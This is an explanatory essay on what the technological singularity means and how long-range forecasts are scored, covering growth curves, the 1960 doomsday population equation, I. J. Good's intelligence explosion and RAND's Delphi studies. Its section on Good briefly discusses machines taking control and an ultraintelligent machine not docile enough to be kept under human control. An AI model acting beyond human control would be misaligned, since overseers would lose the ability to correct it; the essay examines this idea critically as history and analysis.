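# Defining the technological singularity and forecasting long-range change

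## Growth curves, definitions and the scoring of forecasts

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in technological change. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite and the formula describing it no longer gives a value. Writers on technology borrowed the word in the 1950s and have since used it for several different claims. These claims are related to the older question of how far ahead anyone can forecast technological and social change. Some definitions of the singularity depend on a long-range forecast, and others include the claim that such forecasts will fail.

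In 2026 several prominent people said that the singularity had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) lists Elon Musk in January, Sam Altman of OpenAI in July, the founders of the payments company Stripe in August, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in October. By December Altman had moved back to "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Reporters covering Altman defined the word differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined it as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, Kahn as the point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up, and Sanders as the point at which AI passes beyond human control and comprehension.

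The people who answered "no" also disagreed with each other. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, replied that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had given it a precise meaning in a 1993 essay. Under his definition, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, and the acceleration that follows is too rapid for humans to predict or control. They thought AI met neither condition. Yet Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, quoted the same essay to the International Monetary Fund and concluded that the singularity is here. People can also disagree when they share a definition. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*,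 reported that two South African experts agreed on the test but reached opposite verdicts.

Most uses of the word fall into four families:

- Infinite growth: some measurable quantity, such as population or economic output, follows a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.
- Superintelligence: machines come to far surpass the best human minds in practically every field.
- Unpredictability: nobody living before the turning point can foresee what comes after it.
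- Change beyond adaptive capacity: change arrives faster than people and institutions can absorb it while still functioning and deciding well.

One event could satisfy several of these definitions at once. The mathematician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines that then design still better ones, is a route to superintelligence, and Vinge expected unpredictability to follow from it. But none of the four definitions entails the others. For example, a machine could outperform every expert while next year's wheat harvest remained easy to forecast, and a society could fail to cope with a change that everyone had predicted.

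Definitions of the singularity can be compared by asking which quantity is changing, which threshold it has to cross, and what observation would show that it has not crossed it. Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date, and a claim with neither cannot be shown to be wrong.

For superintelligence, the quantity is machine performance relative to that of the best humans, and the threshold is "practically every field". A single important field where human experts still do better would count against the claim. Marcus takes this approach with ten tasks that an AI equal to the best humans should be able to do, drawn from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Riemer and Peter object to the quantity itself. They argue that no single scale of ability covers both humans and machines, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at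 others. That objection is strong against any claim that rests on one overall score, but much weaker against a list of tasks, which doesn't require a single scale.

Adaptive capacity is harder to define precisely, because the definition compares the pace of change with the pace at which people can absorb it. Clark describes progress so quick that it is "hard for humans to keep up", but sets no threshold. One possible measure is the backlog of work waiting to be checked. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical papers addressing more than 370 outstanding problems, and mathematicians may need months or even years to work through the proofs. If such backlogs kept growing across many fields, that would be evidence that change was outpacing people's ability to absorb it, though a backlog in one field may only reflect an unusually busy year.

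Unpredictability can also be measured, by how accurate forecasts are at a given distance into the future, but this requires a way to score them. Infinite growth is the easiest of the four to test because statisticians already count populations and output, and the curve gives the date.

### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives two examples: a bank account at 1 percent interest doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3 percent doubles in about 23. Under Moore's law, a rule of thumb, computing capacity doubles every 18 months. Over fifty years, that is 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. An exponential curve has no special point, however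 steep it looks. Kevin Kenny, one of Felten's commenters, observes that it looks the same from any point on it, with growth always seeming explosive ahead and flat behind.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. A quantity x that starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 percent a year could follow the exponential equation x′ = 0.1x or the hyperbolic equation x′ = 0.1x², where x′ is the amount being added per year at any moment. The exponential growth rate stays at 10 percent a year, while the hyperbolic rate reaches 20 percent when x is 2 and 40 percent when x is 4. The hyperbolic equation has the solution x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), where t is the number of years elapsed, and this formula divides by zero at t = 10.

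The table compares the two with a straight line and an S-shaped curve. The S-shaped curve starts at the same rate but slows as it nears a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.62 |
| 7.5 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 | 2.04 |
| 8.75 | 1.88 | 2.40 | 8 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 50 | 6 | 148 | no meaning | 9.66 |

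The exponential doubles about every 7 years forever. The hyperbola takes 5 years to double the first time, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into ten years. After that, the equation gives meaningless values, such as minus 10 for year 11. A finite-time singularity is therefore primarily a property of a model, which must have stopped describing the world by that date.

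Growth produces a singularity, meaning an infinite value at a finite date, only if the doubling times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite number. Faster-than-exponential growth doesn't always meet this condition. Suppose the doublings took 5 years, then 5/2, then 5/3, then 5/4, and so on. The doubling time would shrink towards zero, but the total time would grow without limit, so the quantity would never become infinite.

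The best-known hyperbola fitted to real data comes from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. The population was then doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, on their curve, the doubling time would have shrunk to five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025, and the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that their paper gave an error bound of plus or minus five and a half years.

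This claim answers all three questions: the quantity is world population, the threshold is infinity, and a census can refute it. It could also be tested before the predicted date, because the curve implied ever-shorter doubling times. Shendruk finds that the formula held until the 1990s and then failed. The paper's forecast was conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues from the original paper's discussion section that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to interrupt that growth first.

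Felten doubts that the AI singularity could be a literal one, arguing that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Population growth is a counterexample, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment under Felten's post. Population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, then at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. Christiano grants that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asks whether they still have room to reach 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would count as a singularity. Felten's conclusion about literal infinity still holds, but much of what people care about does not depend on it if the threshold is finite.

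The S-shaped curve is a constant problem for anyone who extrapolates. In the table, it is only 7 percent below the exponential after ten years, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. Its absolute growth starts to slow after about 20 years, when it passes half its ceiling, and by year 50 the exponential is fifteen times higher. Kenny comments that many natural processes that look exponential are really S-shaped, and that the bend is almost impossible to predict until you have nearly reached it.

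### How to score a forecast

A curve fitted to past data becomes a forecast when someone commits to the future values it gives. Scoring that forecast requires a precise statement, a date, a probability and a baseline to beat, and old long-range forecasts often lack at least one of these. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy collected examples, including a 1980 forecast that world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check. Another, from 1964, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A third, also from 1964, was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which leaves unclear whether a machine that does well only on IQ tests would qualify. Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to score. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million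 inhabitants in 2000, but sources gave no figure for that exact year, and it was unclear what counted as a city.

The probability matters because it is hard to judge a forecaster from hits and misses alone. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they stated 50 percent confidence and badly if they stated 90 percent. Words such as "likely" do not help much, because readers take them to mean very different probabilities.

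The usual measure for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent to each of ten statements about the year 2030, and eight come true. Each of the eight adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, and each of the other two adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 1.6, so the score is 0.16. If the forecaster had claimed certainty on all ten, the eight hits would have added nothing and the two misses 1 each, for a worse score of 0.20. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

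This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, because events given 80 percent happened 80 percent of the time. Calibration alone doesn't show skill. As Open Philanthropy remarks, anyone can look well calibrated by giving 50 percent to the toss of a fair coin. The score therefore has to be compared with a baseline. A score of 0.16 is better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50 percent to everything. But if events of this sort had always happened four times in five, someone who knew only that base rate would also have said 80 percent and scored 0.16, and the forecaster would have added nothing. To beat the base rate, the forecaster has to give higher probabilities to the eight statements that come true than to the two that do not.

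Open Philanthropy suggests using a poll of broadly educated people or a straight-line continuation of the past trend as a baseline for scoring forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used random guessing, the "dart-throwing chimp", which works when the possible answers are fixed in advance. Random guessing gets a question with two answers right half the time and one with three answers right a third of the time. A baseline also makes unpredictability measurable, because the prediction horizon can be defined as the distance into the future beyond which forecasts no longer beat the baseline.

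A singularity would happen at most once, and a single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster who gave it a 70 percent chance should have said 40 percent. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, so the evidence about a forecaster's judgement has to come from smaller questions that are resolved earlier.

### Trends, events, dates and consequences

Forecasts also differ in what they predict, and one sentence can combine several kinds of prediction. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reprints a statement Musk made in April 2024. It contains a trend (dedicated AI hardware growing at least tenfold a year), an event (AI "smarter than any one human") and a date (around the end of 2025), and uses "probably" instead of a numerical probability. Marcus counts the forecast as a failure and notes that by August 2026 Musk was forecasting superhuman performance at anything digital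 by the end of 2027.

A forecast's trend, event and date need separate scoring. The trend can be checked every year against the simple baseline that it continues. The event needs a criterion that both sides accept beforehand, and "smarter" is not one. The date is the riskiest part, since a forecaster can be right that something will happen but wrong by decades about when. It is fairer to ask for a spread, say 10 percent by one year and 50 percent by a later one, and score each. A trend also does not guarantee an event. The hardware could have grown exactly as Musk said without any machine surpassing the best humans, because it is an extra assumption that more computing power leads to more ability.

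Social consequences are the hardest to forecast because they depend on how people respond. In addition to its growth curve, the 1960 population paper predicted that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", which assumed that nobody would have smaller families in the meantime. The consequences of an event can remain unclear even after it happens. Kahn found some mathematicians grieving over OpenAI's papers and questioning the point of going on, while others saw plenty left for humans to do. Sometimes a forecast also makes the usual measure unsuitable for scoring it. According to Sanders, Altman told interviewers in December 2026 that GDP may go down while people's quality of life goes up a lot, which leaves open what to measure instead.

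## 1904 to 1965: the first statements, from Henry Adams to I. J. Good

People were extrapolating technological growth towards a turning point before anyone called it a singularity. The American historian Henry Adams did so in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, using coal as his measure.

### Adams's law

Adams roughly estimated that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the gain came from efficiency, since engines in 1900 got three to four times more power out of each ton than those of 1840 had. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a traveller could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

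Doubling every ten years is exponential growth of about 7 percent a year, or a thousandfold per century. Adams extended this growth to the year 2000, when he predicted every American "would know how to control unlimited power". His arithmetic doesn't support "unlimited", because another century at the same rate gives another thousandfold increase, which is enormous but finite.

Adams thought the growth rate itself had risen over time. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years. He also tried a rule in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. Starting from 10, that gives 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, which is far faster than exponential growth. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), by 1909 Adams had extended his law to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by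 or before 2025. Neither of his 1904 rules would produce that, because both give finite values at every date.

Adams worried more about whether minds could keep up with the power than about the power itself. He wrote that by 1900 the average mind could no longer understand science, and that one more generation of acceleration "would require a new social mind". He also thought that an American of 1900 trying to educate an American of 2000 would be working even more blindly than a Congressman of 1800 preparing people for 1900. The chapter thus already combines a growth curve with the ideas that change may outpace people's ability to adapt and that people cannot foresee what their successors will need.

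The evidence for the law is thin. Adams begins by conceding that "images are not arguments", and much of what follows is imagery. He compares the human mind to a comet falling towards the sun, and cannot say whether it will swing round into a new equilibrium or burn up. He also allows that it may behave like a vegetable and reach its limits of growth. He doubts such a limit mainly because John Stuart Mill and two generations of others had expected growth to level off, and it had not. The discovery of radium had then revealed a huge new store of energy. But growth could still level off, even if it did so fifty years later than forecast.

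### Von Neumann's remark and his essay

The technological sense of "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, who had helped to create game theory and the modern computer. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. This progress, he wrote, "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs, "as we know them", could not continue.

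Later writers usually credit the idea to von Neumann, but the sentence is Ulam's paraphrase. It doesn't record when the two men talked or which of them chose the word "singularity". Ulam's papers (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958) include the draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, with an apology for its haste, and Oppenheimer's reply that he "would not change a word". The draft already has the sentence in its final form.

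People often read more into Ulam's sentence than it contains. It gives no date and doesn't mention intelligent machines. Ulam hedges with "gives the appearance". He writes that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue, which leaves room for human affairs of some other kind afterwards. He does not write that nobody could foresee those later affairs.

Even the mathematical term is ambiguous. The hyperbola 1/(1 − 0.1t) goes to infinity as t approaches 10, and mathematicians call that kind of singularity a pole. In any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. Ulam may have meant "essential" only in its everyday sense, so this is weak evidence about what the two men had in mind. Still, the phrase doesn't imply that either of them expected infinite growth.

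Von Neumann gave his own views in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an article for Fortune's series on America in 1980, "The Fabulous Future". The Free Press singles it out as the one article in the series with a different tone.

Von Neumann's central argument was that faster machines and communications had mainly let people act over larger areas in the same time. They had done little to shorten the time that activities took, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. As long as there was more territory to expand into, this growth in scale had absorbed the tensions that technology created. By 1955 the areas affected were approaching the size of the Earth, so further acceleration could no longer be absorbed in that way. He expected the resulting crisis to develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980, and thought nobody could say how it would end.

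This claim about adaptive capacity has a mechanism and a limit, but the limit is geographic. The essay doesn't measure how much acceleration political institutions could handle once geographic room had run out.

He rejected banning dangerous technologies, writing that "for progress there is no cure". He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that attempts to separate military science from the rest had worked for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would have to last much longer and cover the whole world, and any authority able to enforce it would already have solved the international problems that made it seem necessary. He also thought that prohibition went against the spirit of the industrial age and that people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

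Von Neumann was much more willing to forecast technologies than their consequences. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air", and that deliberate intervention in the climate would probably come about as soon, but neither happened. He did better with computers, which he was sure would spread into industrial control and economic planning. On political and social change, he wrote that the transformations were "not a priori predictable" and that most first guesses about them were wrong. He declined to say whether there would be a major war before 1980.

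Ulam's account of von Neumann's forecasting record is also mixed. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but after 1945 he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once. Ulam suspected that game theory had led him to expect too much rationality in history. These are a friend's recollections, without stated probabilities or a list of the forecasts, so nobody can properly score von Neumann's accuracy.

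The essay is also calmer than the remark in the obituary. Von Neumann recommended a long series of small, correct decisions, which he said would require "patience, flexibility, intelligence". He wrote that humans had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them "after varying amounts of trouble".

### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) gave an equation and a date, neither of which was in the obituary. The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and their paper, published in *Science*, used the word "singularity" in its strict mathematical sense.

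They began with the simplest model of population growth, in which a population of N people grows by aN each year, where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. This assumption gives the S-shaped curve observed for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

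Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for humans. People communicate and can form coalitions, so that a large population comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature. More people make the coalition more effective, which improves living conditions and raises a. They wrote this as

a = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants for the data to determine. When k is 1, annual growth is proportional to N², which is the hyperbolic equation from the previous section. The general solution is

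N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where t is the year, K is a constant and t₀ is the finite-time singularity, which the authors called "doomsday".

A least-squares fit to the 24 population estimates, which run from the time of Christ to 1958, gave these values:

- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, plus or minus 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The formula is N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99. The date 2026.87 is about 13 November 2026. The curve typically differed from the estimates by 7 percent, a close fit for two thousand years of patchy data.

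"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" tried to show how reliable its date was by calculating that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It added that its own extrapolation went only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That percentage is misleading because it measures calendar years since the time of Christ rather than population growth. On the fitted curve, the population doubled fewer than five times between then and 1958, but it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

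The formula also fails for the distant past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which is longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. The paper points this out as a joke and explains that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

In the year 2000, the formula has 26.87 years remaining, and raising 26.87 to the power 0.99 gives 26.0. Dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives 6.88 billion people. The table compares such results, in billions, with United Nations estimates and a simple baseline of steady exponential growth from 1960. The baseline uses the formula's population and growth rate for 1960, the latter being 1.48 percent.

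| Date | Doomsday formula | Steady growth from 1960 | UN estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 3.49 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 5.05 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 5.85 | 7.0 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 7.5 | about 8 |

The formula was 12 percent too low in 1975 and about 12 percent too high in 2000, closer than the baseline in both years. By 2010 it was 55 percent too high, while the baseline was 17 percent too low. The forecast's prediction horizon was therefore a little over forty years. The baseline's later success was partly luck, since actual growth was first faster than 1.48 percent and then slower.

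The formula's mechanism failed well before the population totals showed it. Under the formula, the annual growth rate should have reached 2 percent in about 1977, 3 percent in about 1994 and 10 percent in about 2017. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell. Because the population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the years around 1960, Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Checking the growth rate would have exposed the problem in the 1970s, but someone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast sound for some twenty years after growth had begun to slow.

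The assumed link between living conditions and a did not hold. The paper treated a as a rough measure of the standard of living, so a more capable society would keep adding people at a faster rate. But birth rates fell as countries grew richer. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the break as the end of a loop in which more people produced more technology, which then supported more people. The economist Michael Kremer published a formal economic model of that loop in 1993.

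The paper itself describes the usual demographic objection, that populations in a finite environment eventually settle at some level. Von Foerster and his colleagues replied that technology had kept pace with population for over a hundred generations and would probably do so for at least three more. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) continued the argument in Science that March, bringing together six correspondents and the original authors. The demographers' model was right that growth would eventually slow. But it attributes the slowing to crowding, which doesn't explain why families became smaller in countries with plenty of food.

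"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also proposed stopping the trend, using a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population constant by reducing the average family to just over two children. The paper's forecast depended on growth continuing as before, a condition that newspapers and magazines could easily leave out. Science News omitted it from its 1960 headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*.

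### Good's intelligence explosion

Alexander suggests that AI could restore the broken loop, because it can turn money into researchers without waiting for people to be born and educated. I. J. Good began working on a version of this idea in the 1950s, though he came to it through computing rather than population.

Before Good, Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good added a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

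The argument's best-known form is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Good finished in May 1964 and published in 1965. It can be laid out in steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
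4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 needs further support, because a machine that designs better than any human can't necessarily improve on itself. But if humans designed it, a better designer should be able to go further than they did. One round of improvement is therefore plausible, at least if the first machine was not already close to the best that anyone could build.

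Step 4 is the weak point, despite Good's word "unquestionably", because it depends on the gains from each redesign not shrinking too quickly. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on. Every machine designs a better successor, as step 3 requires, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the original. Good also doesn't say how long each round would take. If each took thirty years, even large improvements would look more like ordinary progress than an explosion.

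Good had considered a possible ceiling in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought it "odds on" that there was none. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it. The essay also describes how the process might start. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. They would educate the result, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

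The later paper also assumes that the step from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence is cheap. Lord Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only average human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He offers no data for this. If he is wrong, machines could match people for a long period without far surpassing them, and the argument as stated would not yet apply.

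According to a book excerpt in Gizmodo, people who quote Good almost always leave out the condition in step 5, and an online collection of his quotations ends the sentence at "need ever make". The condition matters only for the conclusion about inventions. An explosion could happen whether or not the machine was docile, but if it was not, people might have no control over it and every reason to want another invention. The safeguard is also somewhat circular, since people would depend on the machine's cooperation to learn how to secure that cooperation.

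Good did not think the outcome was certain to be safe. He opened the 1965 paper by asserting that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but when he estimated its value he wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. In 1959 he had named utopia and extermination as the alternatives, and thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Vinge later complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences, which is fair in that Good discusses them only briefly.

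The five steps don't require any quantity to become infinite. Good's 1962 essay defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred in any science, and a long run of quick but finite improvements would meet that definition. The steps don't require unpredictability either. Good says that he cannot guess what design principles ultraintelligent machines will devise, and that they will transform society in an unimaginable way, but his argument doesn't depend on either remark. An explosion could occur even if someone had correctly forecast its main results.

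Good predicted the method much better than the dates. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a large artificial neural network, work in parallel and learn by reinforcement, much as a child does, and the leading AI systems of the 2020s share all of these features. In 1962 he guessed that the whole development would arrive in 1978. By 1965 he claimed only that such a machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. None appeared by 2000, so his forecast, a probability above 50 percent, has a Brier score worse than the 0.25 of a 50 percent forecast. He was also sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, a speed that commercial processors reached only around 2000.

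## 1957 to 1970: institutes forecast decades ahead, and Popper says it cannot be done

While Good was guessing dates on his own, American research institutes were asking panels of experts what to expect over the next twenty to fifty years.

The military was the first customer for modern technology forecasting. The National Academies trace the field to *Toward New Horizons* (1945), in which a committee under Theodore von Kármán told the US Army Air Forces what the war's new technology implied and what research should follow. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, began advising the Air Force in the late 1940s, partly by making forecasts. Companies then took up forecasting too, and those in aerospace had to choose their research years before anyone placed an order. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper, credits much of the early growth of futures research to studies at RAND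 and at TRW, an aerospace company.

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, gave RAND's reasons for forecasting decades ahead. Governments were already making decisions about weapons, schools and the rebuilding of cities that would have effects ten to fifty years later. Every such decision relies on some forecast, even if nobody writes it down. Gordon and Helmer argued that since planners would use intuition anyway, they should collect it systematically from people who knew the subject. This argument requires only that a careful guess be better than a casual one. They also thought that new technology was coming into use ever faster, so early warning would be more useful each decade.

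The forecasters' confidence in forecasting came largely from extrapolation, which Time's *The Futurists* called their basic tool. Gordon and Helmer wrote that continuing recent trends usually gave fairly reliable results for five to ten years. Optimism among scientists also helped. One respondent to Gordon and Helmer's study noticed a feeling that "hardly anything is beyond us" and found it strangely at odds with humanists' low confidence in the future.

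### The Delphi method, round by round

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s to get the benefits of a committee without its social pressures. Experts answer questionnaires without meeting, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. This gives an eloquent or famous member less chance to sway the others.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of these were RAND staff or consultants. The others included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and 14 or 15 people typically replied. The science panel's rounds went as follows:

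1. Respondents listed inventions and discoveries that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers merged these into 49 items.
2. For each item, respondents divided their probability among a series of periods running past 2013. The organisers worked out the year by which each person's probability reached 50 percent, and then took the median and quartiles of those years.
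3. The organisers announced a consensus on ten items and invited objections. They chose 17 of the remaining 39 for further study, reworded some of them, and asked people with unusual answers to explain themselves.
4. Respondents saw the majority view beside the dissenters' reasons. They then gave the years by which they would be 50 and 90 percent confident.

For "reliable weather forecasts", the 1964 item that Open Philanthropy later found too vague to score, the panel's median even-chance date was 1975. A quarter of the panel expected that date before 1972, and a quarter expected it after 1988. This range shows how much the experts disagreed with each other, not how unsure each of them was.

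Repeated questioning brought the answers closer together. The median forecast for drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the range covering the middle half of the answers narrowed from between 1984 and 2050 to between 1980 and 2000. Across all the repeated questions, the final range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. Later critics of Delphi pointed out that experts can converge without getting closer to the truth. The panels' membership also kept changing, and 47 percent of the science panel's participants answered only one questionnaire, so some of the narrowing may have come from changes in who answered rather than from participants changing their minds.

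Rewording affected the forecasts too, most of all on the study's question about machine intelligence. The organisers first asked the automation panel to date "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", which is close to defining the singularity as superintelligence. The upper quartile of the answers was "never". The organisers then substituted a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median became 1995, with a range of 1985 to 2025. Finally they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984–2000. The panel had reached agreement, but about a much easier achievement than the original question described. The science panel considered the original wording, and its consensus was that machines would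 not become the most significant intelligence on earth for decades, if ever.

### What became of RAND's forecasts

The table gives some of the study's forecasts, with the range covering the middle half of the answers.

| Forecast | Median | Range | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat's network reached global coverage in 1969 |
| Fertility control by a pill or other simple, cheap means | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Millions of women were using the pill by 1970 |
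| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No commercial fusion plant by 2026 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | None by 2000 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | None by 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | None by 2000 |
| Brain–computer link that extends intelligence (automation panel) | 2010 | 1985–2600 | None by 2010 |

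The two successes were nearly complete in 1964. The first communications satellites were in orbit, and American doctors had been prescribing the pill for several years. The failures needed discoveries nobody had made, or engineering far beyond anything that existed at the time.

The automation panel also misjudged which tasks would be hard for machines. Ranked by median date, its forecasts placed the machine with an IQ of 150 before newspapers sent electronically to the home, which people were reading on the web by the mid-1990s. The same ranking implied that automating offices and services would displace a quarter of the work force by the end of the 1970s, but American employment grew by about 20 million during that decade. A third of the panel expected social upheavals from automation, while the majority thought that measures such as retraining would prevent severe disruption. One respondent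 wrote that technological change was no faster than it had been over the past hundred years and that the level of technology had no relation to the level of employment.

The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, which was about 17 percent too low. Von Foerster's doomsday formula came slightly closer, although only the panel correctly expected growth to slow. The panel thought the world might have about 8 billion people by 2100, but the population reached that number in 2022.

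Only the war panel gave plain probabilities. Its final median estimates were a 10 percent chance of another major war within ten years and about a 20 percent chance within 25. No such war occurred, so the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.04. A single outcome is little evidence of how well the panel judged the danger, though.

Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' medians into descriptions of whole future worlds. In their 1984 world, there would be a permanent base on the Moon, people would have flown past Mars and Venus, and machines would translate between languages. The method exaggerates how likely such a world is. The typical respondent gave an item with a median just before 1984 only about an even chance of happening by then. If ten such items were independent, the chance of all ten happening by then would be about one in a thousand.

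The study measured how agreement weakened with distance. If the median date for an event was x years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from 2x/3 to 5x/3 years ahead. For a median date of 2000, which was 36 years away, that range was 1988 to 2024. The year by which respondents were 90 percent confident an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far ahead as the year by which they were 50 percent confident. These figures show that the experts knew their dates were imprecise, but they cannot show where RAND's prediction horizon lay because they measure opinion rather than error.

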